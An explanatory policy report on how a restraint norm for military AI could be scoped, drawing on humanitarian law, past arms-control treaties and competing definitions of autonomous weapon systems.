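# Which AI-enabled military operations a restraint norm should cover

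## What a restraint norm is and what it can govern

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, suggest targets, steer drones, break into computer networks and plan supplies. Governments disagree about which of these uses they should refrain from. For years the diplomatic debate centred on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The formal talks on these weapons take place in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the debate widened in 2023 to include targeting software, planning and intelligence analysis.

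A restraint norm is a shared standard, legally binding or not, by which states refrain from developing, deploying or using a capability, or from attacking certain kinds of target. A covered capability is a system, function or operation that falls within the norm's wording. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, use "norm" more narrowly, for expectations that carry no legal force until states write them into law. This report uses the wider sense because both binding and non-binding rules matter for military AI.

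Almost nobody expects a norm against all military AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think a total ban is probably infeasible because AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, but they see room for bans on particular applications. The remaining questions are which applications a norm should cover and how to word it.

### Treaty, custom and pledge

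A treaty binds the states that join it. The most important treaty here is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which adds to the Geneva Conventions and contains most of the targeting rules explained below. *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that 169 states had accepted Protocol I by April 2010. The United States had signed but not ratified it.

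Customary law develops from what states do over time in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind a state that never signed a treaty. The reference entry *Protected objects and property* pairs the Protocol's articles on dams, cultural sites and medical units with matching rules from a study of custom, so a state is not exempt from those rules merely because it stayed out of the Protocol.

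A political pledge creates no legal duty, but a state that breaks one loses credibility. Sweijs and Romansky note that some states sign up for the reputation without changing their behaviour. States can also exercise restraint without a written agreement, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives neutron bombs and debris-causing anti-satellite weapons as examples.

A legally binding norm may not restrain a state in practice, because no world police will make the state keep its word. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in the heat of war, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies more than international disapproval does. If they are right, a tacit bargain between two rivals who fear each other may outlast a ratified treaty that one of them no longer cares about.

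### What the wording has to settle

Suppose a town wants quiet in its public park and blames motorbikes. It has to decide which act to forbid.

- Develop: local workshops may not design new models.
- Possess: residents may not own one.
- Deploy: owners may not leave one fuelled and ready at the park gate.
- Use: nobody may ride one in the park.
- Transfer: dealers may not sell to the next town.

Arms agreements can also restrict the use of a weapon without restricting its possession. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* points out that the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession.

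The earlier the stage a rule governs, from development to use, the more civilian work it is likely to restrict and the harder violations are to detect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how nuclear inspectors told two outwardly identical missiles apart by measuring neutrons. They know of no comparable measurement for AI systems. Use is easier to observe than development, though wreckage will often not show whether a person or a program picked the target.

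The town must also decide how to describe what it is forbidding, and here there are four options.

A restraint norm can specify a type of system, a function, an effect or a protected target. Rules for a park show how these differ. A ban on motorbikes specifies a type of system. Any park keeper can apply it, but it doesn't cover quad bikes. A ban on anything that moves under its own power specifies a function. This covers quad bikes, but also electric wheelchairs. A ban on anything louder than conversation at ten metres specifies an effect. It applies to any machine, but somebody has to measure the noise, usually after it has started. A ban on driving any vehicle across the playground specifies a protected target. It keeps the playground safe but doesn't reduce noise in the rest of the park.

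The usual definition of an "autonomous weapon system" (AWS) describes what a weapon does rather than what type of weapon it is, which has slightly odd results. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, observe that some people count landmines as AWS, since a weapon needs no AI to fit the definition. But an AI program that recommends a thousand targets to an officer who approves each one doesn't fit it. A norm defined by the targets it protects avoids this problem because it doesn't need a definition of AI.

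Scharre and Lamberth stress simplicity. "No gas" works because everyone knows what it rules out. Simplicity favours defining a norm by weapon type or protected target rather than by effect, but a norm defined that way misses weapons developed later.

A restraint norm also needs to define "military". *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) reports that some states count policing, border control and disaster relief as military tasks, while others limit the term to the battlefield. A norm on military drones could therefore cover a border patrol in one country but not an identical patrol in a neighbouring one.

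### The targeting cycle

Targeting means deciding what to attack, attacking it and checking the result. Armed forces divide this process in different ways, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases. One hypothetical example is an army that wants to stop ammunition from reaching the enemy's front line.

Commanders set that goal in the first phase, where AI does little so far. Blanchard and Bruun regard direct AI support for such decisions as more of an aspiration than a fact, although wargaming software may influence the goals indirectly.

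In the second phase, analysts look for things whose loss would serve the goal, such as depots, trucks or a bridge, then list them and choose a means of attack. This is the main phase where a decision-support system (DSS) enters the process. A DSS is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. It can flag a person whose habits resemble those of people already under suspicion, suggest a munition, or help estimate the harm to nearby civilians.

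The third phase is the mission itself. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023) lists a finer sequence of steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A DSS can help here too, for example by updating the position of a moving truck. An AWS operates only in this phase, where it identifies, selects and attacks the truck with no further human input.

In the fourth phase, analysts assess the damage, sometimes with software that compares images, and their findings inform the next round. In practice, the phases overlap, and work also moves back to earlier phases.

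Much of the AI in this cycle is used well before anyone fires. Grand-Clément identifies 18 "upstream" tasks, in command, information management, logistics and training, that come before target selection and engagement. She suspects decision-makers may find AI less controversial there, partly because it is less visible. A norm that covers only engagement would cover none of this earlier use, even though the target list largely determines what the weapon hits.

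The same machine can be an autonomous weapon system in one mode and a decision support system in another. The American Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. A norm that simply listed Patriot as covered or not covered would be wrong for one of these modes, so its wording has to specify the modes of operation it covers.

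### Authorisation and its limits

An authorisation is a human decision that permits an operation within stated limits on target, place, time and scale. For example, a commander might authorise a group of drones to attack armoured vehicles in one valley between two and three in the morning, using at most six munitions.

A commander who authorises a pilot to bomb a bridge names the bridge, but a commander who uses an autonomous weapon system (AWS) approves a description of a target, which the system later matches to objects. Blanchard and Bruun describe this as a generalised decision that the system makes specific during the attack. Limits on the attack therefore matter more for an AWS than for a pilot, and designers can build some of them in beforehand, including limits on target type, duration and geographical range.

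Effects go beyond authorisation when they fall outside what the human approved. In the example, this happens if a drone hits a tractor, crosses the ridge into the next valley, is still searching for targets at 3:20, or releases a seventh munition. It can happen without a malfunction, since a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank may be working as designed.

Whether an attack stayed within the commander's authorisation is a different question from whether it was lawful. An enemy tank in the next valley is a lawful target, but a strike on it exceeds an authorisation limited to this valley. If a commander orders the shelling of a working hospital and every shell lands where he wanted, the effects are within his authorisation, but he has committed a crime. Incidental harm can be within the authorisation or outside it. Blast damage to a farmhouse is within it if the commander expected and accepted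 that damage.

A DSS fits this scheme badly. Its errors cause harm only when a person accepts its output and acts on it. By then that person has authorised the strike, so formally nothing has exceeded its limits. Such approval can be a mere formality, which Blanchard and Bruun attribute to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. A norm that covered only machines that overstep their orders would not address this problem.

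### The rules already in force

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI confirms that IHL applies to every means and method of warfare, including AI, so any new restraint norm adds to existing law.

The strictest rules in the law of armed conflict apply to attacks, while a looser duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies to military operations generally. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. Shooting down an incoming bomber is therefore an attack, but compiling a target list or reading the enemy's email is not. It is harder to say whether a cyber operation that disables a network without breaking anything is an attack.

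Three rules recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires the parties to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. It also rules out weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. That last duty is a problem for an AWS out of radio contact, because the system itself may have to recognise that the attack should be called off.

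The article *Legitimate Military Objectives* recounts that the 1949 Geneva Conventions used the term "military objective" without defining it. A binding definition came only with Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I. Under that definition, an object must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage. Both conditions must hold in the circumstances at the time, so an object can gain or lose its status within a day.

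The contribution can arise in four ways. A tank contributes by its nature. A mountain pass contributes by its location if troops must go through it. A hotel contributes by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, if the army plans to turn it into a barracks. A school contributes by its use if soldiers are firing from it. Under the Protocol, a normally civilian place such as a school or a house is presumed to remain civilian if its use is in doubt.

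Tanks are relatively easy for AI to identify, but a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog warns that AI is especially likely to misidentify objects whose status depends on context. For example, a system trained to spot temporary command centres might mistake a peaceful gathering for one if its data reflect local religious customs poorly.

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, and the article provides for no outside inspector. It is debatable whether a program that only gives advice is a "means or method of warfare".

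### Four classes of operation

Autonomous targeting is the use of AWS to select and engage targets. Cyber operations intrude on, disrupt or damage computer networks. Cyber agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step operations with little or no human direction, now conduct some of these operations. Model-assisted planning is the use of AI models, including language models, to propose targets, plans or courses of action. Attacks on infrastructure and compute are strikes or sabotage against systems such as power and water, or against compute infrastructure, which is the data centres, chips, and power and network links that AI runs on.

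The ICRC's list of worrying applications covers autonomous weapon systems, decision support and cyber. The fourth class is included because of what the attacker hits, and it contains two kinds of attack that people often confuse. If a cyber agent shuts down the pumps at a waterworks, AI carries out the attack and the target is ordinary infrastructure. If a missile hits a data centre, AI is the target and the missile may not use any. A norm against the first kind restrains a capability and has to define which agents it covers, while a norm against the second protects a target and has to define which buildings it covers.

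The two can coincide, as when a cyber agent disables the cooling in a data centre, but they can also conflict. Fujimoto and Benz cite Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed deterrence regime in which states answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. That regime depends on the threat to attack AI projects, and a norm that put data centres off limits would remove much of that threat.

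Existing law does not give data centres blanket immunity from attack. The ICRC treats technology companies' property as civilian by default, but specific infrastructure becomes a military objective once a warring party's use of it meets both parts of the Article 52(2) test. Many data centres serve civilian and military customers at once, so the same building may hold hospital records and a targeting system.

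## How earlier arms agreements defined what they covered, 1907 to 2017

Treaty drafters faced these scoping problems long before AI. They had to deal with weapons that keep working after the soldier has left, and with chemicals that both dye factories and armies need. Most of the wordings available for an AI norm today resemble something they tried.

### Mines that outlive their orders

A contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, including a neutral one. Extensive mining in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 made governments want rules to protect neutral trade, according to the entry *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu. They agreed on the convention at The Hague in 1907. Its preamble, in the U.S. State Department's text, describes an outright ban as impossible for the time being.

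Article I requires a floating mine to "become harmless one hour at most" after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. The rule can be applied without knowing the weapon's purpose. The builder has to fit a mechanism that ends the danger soon after human control ends, which limits how long a floating mine can have effects that nobody authorised. This limit doesn't cover anchored mines that stay on their moorings, which the warring parties only have to "do their utmost" to make harmless within a limited time.

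The rest of the convention is weaker. Article II forbids mining an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a state may still do so if it also aims to sink warships. An 1899 declaration on poison gas had a similar gap because it covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas. Scharre and Lamberth recount how Germany exploited this in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters. States whose mines did not meet the 1907 standard promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Under Article VII, the rules apply only if every warring state has joined, so they stop binding anyone once a non-member enters the war.

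Because of such flaws, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, according to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*. It also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or sound. The article still concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines.

### Purpose in place of a list

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 cover a substance unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose. They use this purpose test because a list of forbidden poisons would miss newly invented ones and include some that have legitimate uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but it also killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915.

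The biological treaty bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The chemical treaty counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", provided the types and quantities suit those purposes. Those purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

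Inspectors can't observe intent, so they must judge it largely by quantity. A laboratory with a few milligrams of ricin probably has a peaceful use for it, but no peaceful use would explain a tonne of it in a barracks. The chemical treaty also has schedules of substances that governments must declare, and international inspectors visit the plants. The schedules guide the inspectors but don't limit the definition of a chemical weapon. Chlorine is on none of them, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army fills shells with it.

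The biological treaty has the same kind of test but no inspectors. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) blame the major powers for the collapse and fear that military AI will also end up with voluntary reports that nobody checks.

Purpose tests can also give strange results. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it on enemy troops, a distinction that Scharre and Lamberth find perverse.

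The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines its scope by the designer's purpose instead of the holder's. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether this is their only combat function "or as one of their combat functions". That last phrase closes the gap that "sole object" left open in 1907. The ban does not cover rangefinders that blind someone by accident, or dazzlers, which blind temporarily. It protects people using the naked eye or wearing spectacles, but not people looking through binoculars.

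Scharre and Lamberth credit the laser protocol's success partly to this narrowness, since armies can still use dazzlers to similar effect. They also argue that rules made before a weapon is in use last longer if they specify its intended purpose, because drafters are bad at predicting technical details. The protocol supports their argument, though it was a fairly easy test because armies gave up little.

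### A threshold of harm

American cloud seeding over supply routes in the Vietnam War helped prompt the 1976 convention on environmental modification. The convention bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes if they have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" and are used to damage another member state. It does not restrict peaceful uses.

The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention bans hostile uses of environmental modification that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Its negotiators attached an understanding that defines "widespread" as covering several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" as lasting months or about a season, and "severe" as involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets. An effect needs to meet only one of the three definitions to fall under the ban. An army that seeds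 clouds to soften a few kilometres of road for a week, and does no serious harm, stays below the threshold.

Additional Protocol I, finished a year later, forbids methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" environmental damage. Because it uses "and" instead of "or", damage must meet all three conditions, so the ban covers far less of it.

The 1976 wording covers techniques that nobody had yet invented, but it is hard to apply in advance because an army that tampers with the weather may not know how far the effects will reach.

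### Triggers and technical criteria

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition depends on what sets the mine off. The ban covers a Claymore, which throws steel balls in one direction, if a tripwire fires it but not if a soldier fires it by remote control. It also does not cover mines that need a vehicle to set them off.

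The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions starts with a broad definition, covering munitions that release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. It then exempts a munition that meets all of these criteria:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed "to detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
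- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell qualifies for the cluster treaty's exemption. It carries two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles as they descend. The treaty's drafters were worried about bomblets that scatter over a wide area and lie unexploded in fields, so a weapon's ability to find its own target helps exempt it from the ban. Many opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban that same ability.

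Both treaties open with a promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon and put the exceptions in the definitions. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that the drafters wanted the stigma of a total ban while still allowing the exceptions that states demanded. They think this can work for weapons that already exist, whose features a committee can count and weigh.

The cluster treaty was also negotiated in an unusual way. Wan and colleagues describe how a group of states, tired of vetoes in the CCW, agreed on the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and brought in civil society groups. More than a hundred states joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues still think the treaty has done real damage to the reputations of states that use these weapons, and they recommend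 the same procedure for autonomous weapons.

### The control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods whose export should require a licence. Each government has to write the lists into its own law, since they are not a treaty. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members added a control connected with "intrusion software".

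The members defined intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or modifies "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program runs instructions from outside. They controlled the systems and software that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, which would have put travellers with infected laptops in breach of export controls.

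Much of the trouble came from the word "technology", which includes technical know-how. A security researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing an exploit, which is code that makes the program do something its makers did not intend. To warn a manufacturer abroad, the researcher explains how the exploit works, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software and so require an export licence. Because Wassenaar's general rules exempt published material, a researcher might have needed a licence to tell the manufacturer privately about a flaw, but not to post it online where criminals could read it.

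When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the control in May 2015, many security companies and researchers objected, and the United States renegotiated the wording with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", along with certain tools for software updates. They also substituted the narrower term "command and control" for "operation" and "communication with". Some commercial products for testing a client's defences can still need a licence.

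The 2013 definition described a technique that attackers and defenders both use. The 2017 exemptions in effect added a purpose test based on the recipient. Disclosing a flaw is exempt only if the information goes to people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. This makes the test workable because an exporter can prove who received a file much more easily than why he sent it.

### Detecting cheats without disclosing secrets

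In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain more generally why some technologies are hard to limit by agreement. States need enough information to detect cheating, but inspections that provide it may also disclose secrets. Two properties of a technology determine how bad this trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how much else an inspector would see.

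Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Battleships are easy to tell from merchant ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspections, which would have opened whole shipyards to foreigners. Nuclear fuel plants are harder to classify, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But few other industries or military units depend on the technology, so governments could let inspectors in without revealing much else.

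In 1964, a proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets were on large open pads, which made them easier to tell apart. Washington stopped demanding inspections and agreed with Moscow on limits.

Arms agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses look alike. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fell into this category in the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks failed. Drones and cyber weapons are also in the dead zone. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found there is the Biological Weapons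 Convention, which they consider flawed because nobody can properly verify compliance.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, since the signs of military use are hidden in code that governments will not want to show rivals. This is an extrapolation, because their data set leaves out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve one, such as microprocessors, and these are probably the most similar to AI. They say that including these technologies would have strengthened their result, but concede that states had little reason to seek limits on them in the first place.

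The dead zone also hinders verified agreements more than agreements in general. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the 128 arms control treaties they studied, dating from 1817 to 2021, had no oversight. States do sign rules that nobody can check, though Wan and colleagues consider such treaties fragile. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

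Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, reaches a similarly gloomy forecast by comparing physical weapons with information technologies. Binding treaties cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but in her account the internet, radio and automation have had informal arrangements at best, and she expects the same for advanced AI. Radio is a doubtful example, because the International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations bind its members. However, the union's constitution leaves states their freedom over military radio installations, so this exception gives little reason to expect binding limits on military use.

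### What makes restraint likely

Scharre and Lamberth divide the conditions for arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how horrible a weapon is relative to its military value. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they are so useful. Feasibility depends on whether the line between permitted and prohibited is clear, whether armies can keep to it in combat, whether rivals can verify compliance, and how many states have to agree.

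States failed to keep to partial limits on submarines and bombers in the world wars, even though there was no doubt about what counted as a submarine. The limits allowed some attacks and forbade others, and states soon broke them under the pressure of fighting. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans hold better than rules about when a weapon may be used. They also compare "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", so a complete ban would have to cover some narrow application of AI. But governments don't yet know how useful most applications are or how much harm they will do.

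*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear record. It argues that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. Vaynman and Volpe's findings limit the parallel with AI, because nuclear inspections depended on the technology having few other uses, though norms and expert networks depend on this less.

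Maas considers assurances of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate because he expects many military AI applications to remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce even when everyone does their job. If he is right, a norm that only required a person to be in charge would not keep a system's effects within what that person authorised.

### Which wordings fit software

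The purpose test is harder to apply to programs because it can't rely on its best evidence, which is quantity. Anyone holding a tonne of ricin has to explain why, but the number of copies of an attack program proves nothing about its purpose, because one copy can become a million in an afternoon. Evidence of purpose has to come from the customer, the contract or the training data instead. The most useful precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states consider who will receive an export.

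A definition based on what a system was designed to do would cover a program that engineers trained to recognise artillery, but not a general language model. Nobody specifically designed such a model to choose targets, yet a staff officer can use it for that by typing a request. A norm could cover the request instead of the model, but it would then restrict how the model is used, and rivals would rarely see a violation.

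The Mine Ban Convention's trigger test would also work well for autonomous weapons. The Convention bans a Claymore mine rigged with a tripwire but allows one that a person detonates. A norm could likewise distinguish between Patriot's auto-fire and manual modes. The test doesn't help with decision-support systems, because a person always gives the order.

The 1907 mine rule also suits software well. Engineers can build a drone or a cyber agent that shuts down when a timer expires or it loses contact with its operator. But a rival can't see the timer from outside, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could change its software as soon as inspectors left. The rule would therefore work better as a design standard that a state applies to its own weapons than as a promise that other states can check.

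A threshold of harm is attractive for cyber operations because states can apply it without inspecting code. Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggest that states manage behaviour when they can't limit capabilities, but they admit that a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

The cluster treaty's numerical criteria are the hardest to transfer, because an algorithm has no weight and any figure chosen to describe one may soon be out of date. Scharre and Lamberth propose basing limits on something physical instead. States worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, intelligent or not. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly banned ground-launched missiles by range, whatever warhead they carried. Such a ban also covers weapons nobody objected to. A cyber agent has no physical form to measure, so a norm would have to specify its conduct,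 its effects, the computers it runs on or the places it may not attack, as India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement did for nuclear installations.

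## Autonomous targeting, 2012 to 2025

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system (AWS), it finds and attacks targets without further human input. It relies on a sensor, such as a radar, a thermal camera or a pressure plate, and on a target profile, a stored description of what to attack. The profile can be as simple as the weight that sets off an anti-vehicle mine, or as complex as a neural network trained on thousands of pictures of tanks. When the sensor detects something that matches the profile, the weapon fires, dives or explodes.

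With the more elaborate profiles, a match is a matter of degree. Suppose the software rates how likely a shape is to be a tank, and the engineers let the weapon attack at 90% or above. If they raise the threshold to 99%, the weapon will attack fewer tractors by mistake but also miss more tanks. The ratings are only reliable in conditions that resemble the training pictures, so a threshold that worked in a summer trial may fail in snow.

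### What the operator knows at launch

The American Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. In automatic mode, its radar detects objects closing fast on the ship, tracks the most threatening one and aims the gun, which fires without an order. The operator knows where the ship is and roughly who else is nearby, and can stop the gun, although an engagement lasts only seconds. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, which matched its target profile, although nobody had meant it to shoot there. The battleship USS Missouri had released the chaff, a radar-reflecting material, as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

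The Israeli Harpy is a drone with a warhead, built to destroy air-defence radars. Unlike Phalanx, which responds to approaching threats, it searches for targets. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find radars. The drone circles, detects radar signals, compares them with a library of known types and dives into a radar that matches. The crew knows the kind of target and the area, but not which radar the Harpy will hit, when it will strike, or who will be nearby.

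The third weapon is a small attack drone of a kind now common in Ukraine. The pilot flies it by video and marks a vehicle on the screen. Near the target, jamming cuts the link, and image-tracking software steers the drone the rest of the way. This pilot knows exactly which vehicle the drone is attacking, but he last saw it when the link was cut. If a family runs up to the vehicle five seconds later, he can't call off the attack. If the tracker loses the vehicle behind a barn and locks on to a similar one, the drone has in effect chosen a new target.

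### The American definition

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), in November 2012. As the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, the directive counted a weapon as an AWS if, after activation, it could "select and engage targets" without further input from "a human operator". The current published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops the word "human", but the meaning is the same because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

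The distinction depends mostly on the word "select". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a particular model of tank is not. Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an AWS, and so is the Harpy, because "radars of this type" describes a class. The drone with the marked vehicle is semi-autonomous, but it would be an AWS if its pilot had told it to attack any tank it found in a given square kilometre.

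The classification can depend on how the crew uses the weapon as well as on the weapon itself. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets the crew selected. A crew that fired the same missile into an area and let it pick any ship there would be using it as an autonomous weapon system.

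The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban any weapon. In a 2018 white paper, American officials described "appropriate" as a flexible term. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to break off or request the operator's input. This rule addresses effects beyond what was authorised, and works much like the 1907 rule that a drifting mine must soon become harmless, except that one government applies it to its own designs.

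Three senior officials must approve most AWS before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. This review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles by engaging "materiel" (equipment rather than people), or weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A gun like Phalanx therefore needs no senior review when it defends a crewed ship against missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain it.

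Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through it. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on individual weapons' reviews. The process may have stopped several bad designs or hardly ever been needed.

### What the directive leaves out

The 2023 directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had already excluded cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations.

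This directive would require the senior approvals for a drone that chose by itself to bomb a power station, but not for a program that chose by itself to break into the station's controls and wreck the turbines. The law of war would still apply to the program. The directive excludes such programs in a list separate from its definition, which could otherwise include them because a cyber agent can select and engage targets and the directive covers some non-kinetic force. A treaty that copied the American definition might therefore cover cyber agents unless it also copied the list.

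The same list excludes mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion probably covers most software that only recommends targets. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, the police or border control.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. This worried Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who wrote to the Defense Secretary a week later that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing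 such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces.

Others want to change the definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a limited update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. That would greatly widen the scope, because much of the chain is software that the present directive does not cover.

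It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. A November 2026 paper on definitions, discussed below, still quotes the 2023 wording as the American position. The Pentagon is also setting up a new command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set deadlines for the command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

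### The ICRC, Britain and China

Since 2014, the ICRC has defined AWS by their autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, which covers much the same weapons as the American definition. In its 2021 position, the ICRC added that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The Harpy fits that description more clearly than Phalanx, whose operator at least knows where the shooting will happen.

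Britain defined autonomy much more strictly. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon at the time could do this, so the government could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The 2022 doctrine that replaced it uses a less strict definition, but still states that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft.

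China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) had five characteristics: it is lethal, operates without human intervention or control during its whole task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, adding an off switch is enough to exclude it. Phalanx has an off switch and the Harpy doesn't learn, so neither would qualify, and a drone that hunted soldiers for an hour could be excluded for either reason. China said in the same year that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but a ban with this scope would have restricted it very little.

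### Lundgren and Wood's modular definition

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that both kinds of definition fail. They think a definition of autonomous weapon systems should suit the purpose it is used for, just as Newton's concepts are wrong at very high speeds but still right for building a bridge. They also ask that a starting definition be neutral about whether the weapons are acceptable, whether they exist yet, and what armies use them for.

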